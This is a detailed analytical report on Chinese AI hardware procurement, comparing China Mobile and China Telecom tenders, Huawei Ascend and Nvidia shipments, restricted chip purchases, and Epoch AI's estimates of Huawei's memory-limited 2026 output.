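The AI hardware China Mobile buys for itself now uses mostly Chinese chips, most often Huawei's. In its 2025–26 tender for machines that run AI models, about two-thirds of the money went to equipment that works with Huawei's CANN software. The other third went to equipment compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, much of it built around chips from Baidu's subsidiary Kunlunxin. The hardware in the contract China Mobile Guangdong won was therefore typical of what the group buys. But China Mobile may not be the buyer in that contract, because a tender with a very similar name suggests the hardware is for a customer in Shenzhen.

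### A possible match for the February contract

*今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 钛媒体, reviews data center contracts worth at least 100 million yuan awarded between January and July 2026. It mentions a tender that bars all imported hardware and software, 光明大装置算力服务支撑平台采购项目 (roughly "procurement of a computing power service support platform for the Guangming large facility").

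TechNode called the February project "a computing power service support platform", a word-for-word translation of the middle of that name. Guangming is a district of Shenzhen, in Guangdong province, with a cluster of large research facilities. 大装置, "large installation", is common shorthand for such a facility. A translator who didn't recognize the shorthand could easily have produced TechNode's other phrase, "its large-scale computing platform".

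The two are probably the same project, because the wording, the ban on imports and the province all match. This isn't certain, since 钛媒体 doesn't give the tender's buyer, winner or exact price. If they are the same, the customer was most likely a public body or research institution in Guangming, and China Mobile Guangdong was the seller. Anyone looking for the award notice can search for the full project name.

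The review covers 158 awards worth more than 113 billion yuan in total, or about 715 million each on average. The 155 million yuan contract was about a fifth of that average, although a few very large projects pull the average up. The state carriers accounted for more than half of the projects and over 55 billion yuan.

### China Mobile's AI hardware tenders

China Mobile's own tenders are much larger than the February contract. The table lists the main ones for AI accelerators since 2024. The 2024 figures are approximate and come from Chinese trade press of the time.

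| Award | Equipment | Value (yuan) | Required software | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Nearly 8,000 AI training servers | About 19 billion | Probably CANN, judging by the winners | Huawei partners, including Henan Kunlun and Huakun Zhenyu |
| Summer 2025, packages 1–4 (Wallstreetcn) | Servers for running models; quantity not given | Over 1.7 billion with tax | CUDA-compatible | ZTE (885 million), H3C (548 million), Inspur (297 million) |
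| Summer 2025, packages 5–6 (Wallstreetcn) | Servers for running models; quantity not given | About 3.4 billion with tax | CANN | Henan Kunlun (837 million), Huakun Zhenyu (668 million), Changjiang Computing (597 million), probably others |
| April 2026 (快科技) | 6,208 cards in supernodes | 2.06 billion | CANN | Not given |
| August 2026 (快科技) | 3,840 cards in supernodes | About 1.29 billion before tax | CANN | Changjiang Computing (1,920 cards), Powerleader (768), Henan Kunlun (768), Huakun Zhenyu (384) |
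| Autumn 2026 (智东西) | 20,480 cards in supernodes, with switches and storage | About 11.7 billion before tax | Not given | Huakun Zhenyu (6,144 cards), Powerleader (5,120), Huaqi (4,096), Baixin (3,072), Shenzhou Kuntai (2,048) |

The three 2026 orders add up to 30,528 cards, about 150 times as many as the February platform would have at 160 petaFLOPS.

Headlines about these tenders can exaggerate what a company won, because each bidder quotes a price for the whole package even if it will supply only part. For example, Digital China announced on 24 November that its subsidiary Shenzhou Kuntai had bid 11.666 billion yuan in the autumn tender. The subsidiary won 2,048 of the 20,480 cards, so its share is worth about 1.17 billion yuan before tax.

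The chips in the autumn order are probably Huawei's too, but this is an inference because 智东西 doesn't name the chip. It describes all five winners as partners in China's domestic computing industry. Huakun Zhenyu and Powerleader supplied Ascend machines to China Mobile in August. In June, those two and Baixin were among the winners of a China Telecom package for servers with Huawei processors. They usually work with Huawei hardware, but they can build other kinds of servers too.

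### Chinese chips from other makers

Much of the money for the CUDA packages in the 2025 tender went to Kunlunxin rather than Nvidia. Kunlunxin's orders for China Mobile's projects, worth over 1 billion yuan, came through suppliers such as H3C and ZTE, Reuters reported.

Those two companies together won about 1.43 billion yuan of the CUDA packages. If all of Kunlunxin's orders for this tender came through them, its chips account for at least 70% of that sum. The rest also had to cover the servers, so little of it could have gone to Nvidia. Inspur could have spent its 297 million yuan share on any CUDA-compatible chips.

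(Henan Kunlun, the Huawei partner in the table, is a different company from Kunlunxin.)

China Mobile has also used chips from two other Chinese designers, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025). Its computing center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, uses GPUs from Biren Technology, and Cambricon Technologies took part in building its center in Harbin. The 3,840 Ascend cards from the August tender are also going to Hohhot, 快科技 reported. The Hohhot site will therefore hold chips from at least two competing Chinese makers.

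China Telecom also uses several chip suppliers. Its data center in Xining, in the western province of Qinghai, runs mainly on chips from Alibaba's T-Head unit, with others from MetaX, Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame. In Shaoguan, Guangdong, it worked with Huawei on a center built around an Ascend supernode.

According to MLex, the carriers have bought foreign AI chips only occasionally, in response to customer demand. Large private companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were more enthusiastic buyers of Nvidia's H20. A state carrier's purchase of Ascend chips in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of lost Nvidia sales than the same purchase by ByteDance would be.

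### Why a carrier might spread its orders

China Mobile's tender rules often split an order between server makers. According to C114通信网, the top bidder for the larger package in the August tender would get 1,920 cards and the runner-up 768, although a single winner could take everything. The autumn order went to five companies, in shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%.

The most obvious reason to split the order is to reduce the risk of late delivery. The autumn winners have 30 days to supply their machines, and if one of five companies runs late, China Mobile still gets most of its order on time. Splitting the order also keeps several companies in business to compete for the next tender, which should help hold prices down.

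Dividing an order among companies that all use Ascend still leaves China Mobile dependent on Huawei for the chips. A factory problem at Huawei, a design fault or a new round of US sanctions could affect all of these suppliers at once. To reduce that risk, China Mobile has to buy from other chip makers as well, which it did in the CUDA packages.

Customers' software is another reason to buy more than one kind of chip. The carriers rent out computing power, and customers with CUDA programs have less code to rewrite for Kunlunxin's chips than for Ascend. A carrier that owns both can put those customers on Kunlunxin's chips and use Ascend for customers who have already adapted their programs to CANN.

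Beijing may also prefer its state companies to support several chip designers, since a carrier's order gives a designer revenue and a large-scale test of its product. The tender reports contain no direct evidence of this preference.

When a carrier spreads its orders across different types of chip, its engineers have to maintain separate software for each type, and it is difficult to train one model efficiently across a mixture of them. This may be why China Mobile reserved whole packages for either CANN or CUDA-compatible machines instead of mixing the two.

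One winner of the autumn tender also has a financial tie to the buyer. Huaqi belongs to the camera maker Dahua, and China Mobile owns more than 5% of Dahua, according to 智东西. The award exceeded the amount Dahua's board had expected for such deals, 第一财经 reported in *大华股份：子公司中标约26.3亿元中国移动AI超节点设备采购项目* (2026). Dahua says the price was fair because an open tender set it.

### China Telecom's June 2026 server order

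China Telecom's June 2026 order for 40,000 servers was a much bigger win for Huawei than the February contract. The servers are built around general-purpose processors, which run databases, websites and ordinary business software, rather than AI chips like Nvidia's. Intel and AMD are the foreign suppliers losing this business.

The order had a budget ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan and was split into two packages, according to Liu. The larger was for 28,000 servers tied to Huawei's Kunpeng processors, which use the Arm design common in phones. The other was for 12,000 "C86" servers, which use Chinese processors that can run software written for Intel and AMD chips. 钛媒体 links these to the Chinese chip designer Hygon and calls the order the first of its kind to be 100% domestic.

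Huawei didn't bid. All six companies that won the larger package had public links to Kunpeng, and by one count cited by The Next Web they took about 8.16 billion yuan, or 71% of the order. The leading bids that 智东西 reported, 8.149 billion yuan for the larger package and 3.287 billion for the smaller, give almost the same result:

8.149 ÷ (8.149 + 3.287) = 71%

This is the share won by companies linked to Huawei. Huawei's own revenue will be lower, because the server makers must pay for memory, disks and assembly and keep some profit. The notices don't list the processors in the winning machines, so the count assumes that every server in the package will use Kunpeng.

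China Mobile's tender for ordinary servers came to about 17.7 billion yuan, according to C114通信网's *177亿元！中国移动2026-2027年PC服务器集采落地，谁是最大赢家？* (2026). Of the roughly 62,900 servers, 40,896 (65%) use Arm processors. The servers averaged about 281,000 yuan each, less than the 336,000 yuan China Mobile paid for each Ascend card in August. The other carriers are also switching to domestic hardware. More than 90% of the 87,000 servers in China Unicom's 2025 tender were domestic, Wallstreetcn reported.

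These orders are good evidence that the carriers are replacing American technology in general, but they don't count toward Nvidia's losses because they are for a different product.

### The 2028 target

MLex reported in October 2025 that China Mobile planned to build China's largest and most advanced AI computing network by 2028 and run it entirely on Chinese chips. MLex did not report any commitment to remove foreign chips from the company's other data centers or to stop buying them.

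The original statement hasn't been found. MLex paraphrases it without naming the speaker or the occasion. The exact wording matters because a pledge about "the network" could cover one new project or everything the group operates.

The planned network would include a cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards with more than 100 exaFLOPS of computing power. If both figures describe the same machines at FP16, each card would need to reach 1 petaFLOPS, above the 910C's 0.78. China Mobile would therefore need newer chips, more cards or a lower precision.

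The 100 exaFLOPS target is also less ambitious than it may look. The group already had 61.3 exaFLOPS of AI computing in mid-2025, according to Wallstreetcn, but had built only 33.3 of that itself. The target would triple the capacity it has built itself.

### Spending plans for 2027 and beyond

China Mobile planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing in 2025, about a quarter of its capital spending. It plans to spend more than 100 billion in 2027, as Li reported. The two figures may not cover exactly the same things, but spending on this scale would be a large increase by any definition. The February contract is tiny beside it:

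155 million ÷ 100 billion = 0.155%, or about 0.16%

This comparison only gives a sense of scale. The contract is from a different year, and if China Mobile Guangdong was the seller, the 155 million yuan was income for the group.

Much of the money will have to go into buildings and power. China Mobile began building three computing parks in 2026 that should together provide 1.5 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *China Mobile Plans 2027 Computing Outlay Above 100 Billion Yuan* (2026). It plans to start two more in 2027, which would bring its planned total to seven. Huawei's CloudMatrix machine uses an estimated 1,456 watts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million chips, or fewer if some of that power goes to cooling.

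China is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, according to Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026). State companies including China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centers. Spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would be additional.

The plan averages 400 billion yuan a year, so China Mobile's 2027 budget equals about a quarter of one year's spending. It's unclear how much of that budget would count towards the plan. Government agencies were still drafting the plan when Capacity described it in June 2026, and the final version could differ.

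At least 80% of the technology, such as AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers including Huawei. The report doesn't specify whether that means 80% of the spending or of the chips. Either way, foreign suppliers could provide up to a fifth, so the target is looser than the all-domestic rule for China Mobile's 2028 network. The carriers could also meet the whole target with chips from Huawei's Chinese rivals.

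### The 13.6% figure

The statistic that only 13.6% of 2026 AI projects were running by November is national, but it has been misread as a figure for China Mobile. *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026), an article on an investment news site, covers both the carrier's spending plans and delays across the industry. Its summary in search results mentions China Mobile's 100 billion yuan plan and then states that "only 13.6% of this year's AI projects are running", so anyone who read only the summary would think the projects were China Mobile's.

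The body of the article attributes the figure to the market research company CINNO. By CINNO's count, projects already delivered or running made up 13.6% of the value of China's AI computing projects in the third quarter of 2026, while those still in planning or preparation made up 71.6%. 金融界's *机构：第三季度中国智能算力中心产业投资额同比增长34.4%* (2026) confirms that the total of 728.8 billion yuan was for the whole country. That total is more than seven times what China Mobile plans to spend on computing in all of 2027.

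In money, the percentages work out as follows:

Running or delivered: 728.8 × 13.6% = about 99 billion yuan

Planned: 728.8 × 71.6% = about 522 billion yuan

The remaining 108 billion or so is presumably under construction. CINNO's figures also stop at the end of September, although the article came out in November.

When investment is growing quickly, it is normal for only a small share of projects to be running, because many have only just begun. China's total AI computing capacity rose 146% in the year to September, to 2,592 exaFLOPS, according to 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026), so a lot of equipment was clearly coming into service.

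Power connections do cause delays, though. Sean reports that industry sources told Shanghai Securities News a data center hall takes four or five months to build, while approval for the electrical substation that feeds it takes about 18 months. China Mobile's suppliers can deliver thousands of cards in 30 days to a site that has no power for them. The February platform would have been much easier to connect because, at about 300 kilowatts, it could probably have gone into an existing data center without a new substation.

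## What other Chinese buyers choose and how many chips Huawei can make

A state carrier's project is a poor guide to what other Chinese companies buy. Large private companies were slow to adopt the Ascend 910C, and in the first half of 2026 Nvidia still shipped more AI accelerators in China than Huawei did. Private demand for Huawei's newer chips has since grown quickly, but Huawei can't make enough of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's production is limited most by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese factories are only beginning to produce.

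### Sales in the first half of 2026

The market research company IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China between January and June 2026, or 34% of the market, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. The total market was therefore about 2 million chips:

678,000 ÷ 0.34 = about 2.0 million

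Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the same shares. These shares don't support Eric Xu's claim that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, at least for those six months, though Huawei may have moved ahead since.

IDC doesn't break down the 678,000 Nvidia chips by product. Very few can have been H200s sold under the new US policy, since hardly any had arrived by July. The rest could include weaker cards that need no license and restricted chips that reached China by other routes. IDC also counts a modest card and a top-end processor as one unit each, so these shares don't measure computing power.

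In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips made up more than half of the market, but that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

### Private companies and the 950PR

Industry sources told Reuters that Huawei struggled to sell the 910C in large quantities to big private technology companies, even though the government was urging them to buy domestic chips (BNN Bloomberg, *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*, 2026). The carriers were buying thousands of Ascend machines over the same period.

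The March 2026 report described a change in attitude. ByteDance and Alibaba had tested samples of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950PR, and planned to order it. The sources said this was because the new chip works better with CUDA and responds faster.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei added circuits to the 950 that can run a program as many separate threads, as Nvidia's chips do, even though it was making the processor smaller. As a result, programmers have to redesign less of their CUDA code.

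The faster responses are more surprising, because the 950PR can move only 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory, half the 910C's rate. Its support for 4-bit numbers probably makes up for this. A 4-bit parameter is half the size of an 8-bit one, so the 950PR can fetch as many 4-bit parameters per second as the 910C can fetch 8-bit ones. The sources described the gain in raw computing power as small, which also fits the chips' speeds at their lowest precision, 2 petaFLOPS for the 950PR and about 1.5 for the 910C.

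After DeepSeek released its V4 models in April, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba contacted Huawei about new chip orders, and companies that rent out computing power hurried to do the same, Reuters reported on 29 April. Chinese cloud providers later ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950 chips, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

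DeepSeek's own plan is the largest known for a single site. It intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, the version of the 950 with faster memory, at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The Next Web puts the site in the city of Ulanqab, with about one gigawatt of power and a partial opening in late 2027 or early 2028. If a 950DT needs as much power as a chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix machine, 160,000 of them would use less than a quarter of that:

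160,000 × 1,456 watts = about 233 megawatts

DeepSeek might not fill the rest with Huawei chips, because it is reportedly designing its own chip. It also hasn't confirmed the project, and nobody has reported a signed contract.

### Orders that Nvidia can't fill

Private companies are still trying to buy from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, or over $35 billion in total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from October. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers rather than large AI clusters, but it complies with US export rules. Engineers who have spent years writing CUDA programs can use it without changing much.

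Nvidia has told customers it can't guarantee delivery. One source said buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, while orders from China had passed 6 million.

Chinese orders for Nvidia's cards had reached $70 billion by November, and Nvidia expected to deliver roughly 1% of the cards over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, which cites Bloomberg.

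The orders probably overstate what the buyers need. At IDC's rate of 2 million accelerators every six months, 6 million cards would equal 18 months of sales by all makers in China combined. A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order more than it needs. Even so, the rush for a second-tier Nvidia product shows that many private buyers would choose Nvidia if they could.

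Smaller AI users also plan to shift spending toward domestic chips. Bloomberg Intelligence asked 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies how they divide their accelerator budgets (Gao, 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*). Domestic chips got 30% of these budgets in July 2026, and the executives planned to raise that to 46% within a year, which would still leave more than half for foreign chips. The sample is small, and the companies could change their plans if the chips don't arrive.

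### Reuters' review of 150 documents

Reuters found Chinese projects and equipment deals worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) built around Nvidia's restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Reuters identified them from more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. The buyers include universities, regional computing centers and ventures backed by local governments, so publicly funded buyers don't always choose Huawei.

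The 23 billion yuan total is much higher than actual spending on Nvidia chips because it includes buildings and power systems. It also combines planned investments, signed contracts and finished installations without a breakdown. One site in the northwestern province of Gansu was expected to have thousands of Nvidia chips installed before the end of the year, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they arrived.

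The review can't show how common such projects are, because the reporters looked for Nvidia hardware and didn't count comparable projects that use other chips. The 23 billion yuan total is about 3% of the 728.8 billion yuan that CINNO counted in AI computing projects nationwide in the third quarter of 2026, though the two totals may cover different periods. Reuters could also have missed projects whose documents don't name the chip.

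### Universities and research institutes

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* analyzed procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted, US-designed AI chips for 11.94 million yuan, or about 213,000 yuan per chip. Those 56 chips are about a quarter of the number of accelerators the February platform would need for 160 petaFLOPS.

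The true number is probably higher, because C4ADS found that restricted chips often appear inside large orders for many products, where they are easy to miss. Regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products handle many of the sales. The buyers were in six cities, from Beijing to Kunming in the southwest.

The examples in the fact sheet are at different stages. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, had awarded a contract that included four A100s, and the supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University had only published a tender, for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to help operate a container terminal remotely. A third entry, for a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China, doesn't specify a chip. C4ADS keeps the underlying contracts on file and provides them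 on request, so readers can't check the count from the fact sheet alone.

Such purchases continued after the period C4ADS studied. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026) identifies the buyer as Northwestern Polytechnical University, which paid 874,700 yuan for two chips, or more than $60,000 each. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's newer and faster B300 at roughly $40,000, so the university appears to have paid a large premium, unless its price included other equipment.

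Most of these records cover only purchases. Evidence of restricted chips running in a Chinese data center is rarer. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes one case, in which Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the server maker Gigabyte.

| Stage | Buyer or site | Chips | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia (TechNode) | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Whether it has signed a contract |
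| Planned | Data center in Gansu (AsiaOne) | Thousands of Nvidia chips | Whether they arrived |
| Out to tender | Shanghai Maritime University (C4ADS) | Two A800s, ten RTX 4090s | Whether anyone won |
| Ordered | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (BNN Bloomberg) | Over 3 million RTX PRO 5500s | How many Nvidia will deliver |
| Contract awarded | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (C4ADS) | Four A100s | Whether they are in use |
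| Installed | Chinese data center (Bonifacic) | A rack of GB300s | How many other sites have them |

The contract China Mobile Guangdong won belongs in the "contract awarded" row because nobody has reported that its chips have arrived or are running.

### How many chips Huawei will make in 2026

Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg. The company sent samples to customers in January, scheduled mass production for April and expected full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026.

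Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and works out how many chips that memory allows. To compare chips of different speeds, it converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed. An Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8. Applying those ratios to each line of the estimate gives:

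| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 339,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | About 880,000 |

Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents:

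880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 3.8%

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Even at the high end of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's share of computing power is only 6%.

Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are for customers worldwide, and most will never enter China, so the 4% figure doesn't measure how much of Chinese demand Huawei can meet. In the Chinese market, IDC's count puts Huawei close behind Nvidia.

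The comparison also uses rated arithmetic speed, which favours Nvidia. Ascend chips are less far behind on memory bandwidth, where Huawei's 1.5 million units would provide between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total. But Epoch thinks Huawei's less mature software makes the real gap wider than the rated one.

Other figures broadly support the 1.5 million. According to Epoch AI, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected the same number. IDC's 572,000 for the first half would leave about 928,000 for the second, a 62% increase. That is plausible because the 950PR was not due to ship in volume until the summer. The main disagreement is over the 910C, for which Bloomberg gave 600,000 and Epoch 430,000. But Bloomberg reported a plan, while Epoch estimated how many chips the available memory would allow.

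### Why memory sets the limit

Huawei can't finish a 910C or a 950DT without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), however many processors it has. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking thin memory chips and connecting them vertically. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in very large quantities. US rules have barred its sale to China since the end of 2024.

Epoch AI works through Huawei's supply in roughly these steps:

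1. **The stockpile.** Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the ban. Epoch assumes 80% went to Huawei, which gives 10.4 million.
2. **What Huawei has used.** It made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, or 6.1 million stacks in finished chips. Epoch assumes one chip in five fails during packaging, which raises the number used to 7.6 million.
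3. **What is left.** The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs, after the same packaging losses. HBM smuggled in during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which brings the total to 430,000.
4. **Chinese production.** The memory maker CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers of HBM a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of that growth comes too late for 2026. Epoch gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's output and all of a smaller producer's, enough for 240,000 950DTs.
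5. **Continued smuggling.** Epoch looked at two distributors of Samsung memory and treated any unusual rise in their revenue as sales of smuggled HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that would supply another 80,000 950DTs. Epoch describes this estimate as highly speculative.

Huawei can't use the stockpiled memory in the 950DT, which needs 24-gigabyte stacks of a later type. The stockpiled stacks hold 16 gigabytes each and are too slow. This is why Huawei would keep making 910Cs while it introduces their successor.

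The 910C estimate depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the leftover stacks would be enough for only about 150,000 chips, not 280,000. But Huawei's total output would fall only from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 3.4%, so the main conclusion would not change.

Huawei avoids part of the problem with the 950PR, which uses ordinary memory instead of HBM. This memory has lower bandwidth, but that matters less for processing prompts, the task Huawei designed the chip for.

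HBM supply can't explain a shortage of the 950PR, though, because the chip doesn't use HBM. Reuters instead attributes the 950's expected shortfall to US export controls, which keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. Without that equipment, SMIC, which makes the processors, has to use a more complicated process that wastes more silicon.

Huawei seems to have designed the 950 around this weakness as well. According to Epoch AI, the 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch's illustration, a defect rate that leaves 70% of small phone chips working would leave about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies working, compared with 18% of the larger ones. SMIC's actual defect rate may be quite different, but the smaller die would be more likely to work whatever the rate is.

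Chinese HBM production is growing quickly, and Epoch expects CXMT to start 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. Nvidia's chips are also getting faster, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% of Nvidia's computing power that year if it used Chinese HBM alone. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China could supply would raise that to about 11% and cost more than $40 billion.

### What an order means during a shortage

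When chips are scarce, a signed contract gives the buyer a place in the queue. DeepSeek's timetable depends on how fast Huawei can produce chips, according to The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026). The shortage also affects people who use DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek said it could cut the price of its V4-Pro model significantly once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 supernodes at scale, Reuters reported.

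One large customer can also delay many others. Epoch's estimate allows for 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and DeepSeek wants at least half that number:

160,000 ÷ 320,000 = 50%

DeepSeek won't need them all in 2026, because its site opens late in 2027 at the earliest. But ByteDance and the carriers can't have any 950DT that Huawei sets aside for DeepSeek. China Mobile's autumn order, by contrast, allowed only 30 days for delivery, so its suppliers needed chips in stock or a firm promise from the chip maker. If a state carrier gets priority, its quick deliveries show how Huawei or Beijing ranks customers but are weak evidence of how many chips everyone else can get.

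Scarcity also makes it harder to tell what buyers prefer. A company that orders both RTX PRO 5500s and Ascend 950PRs may be taking whatever it can get. In that case, adding up the orders would count the same need twice, and whichever chips arrive first could be mistaken for the ones the company prefers.

The February platform was small enough to avoid most of this. Its roughly 205 chips are less than 0.05% of Epoch's estimate for 910C production in 2026, so Huawei could have supplied them from a few days' output at most. Expanding it later may be harder. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, and after that customers who want more 910Cs may have to accept a different Ascend chip.
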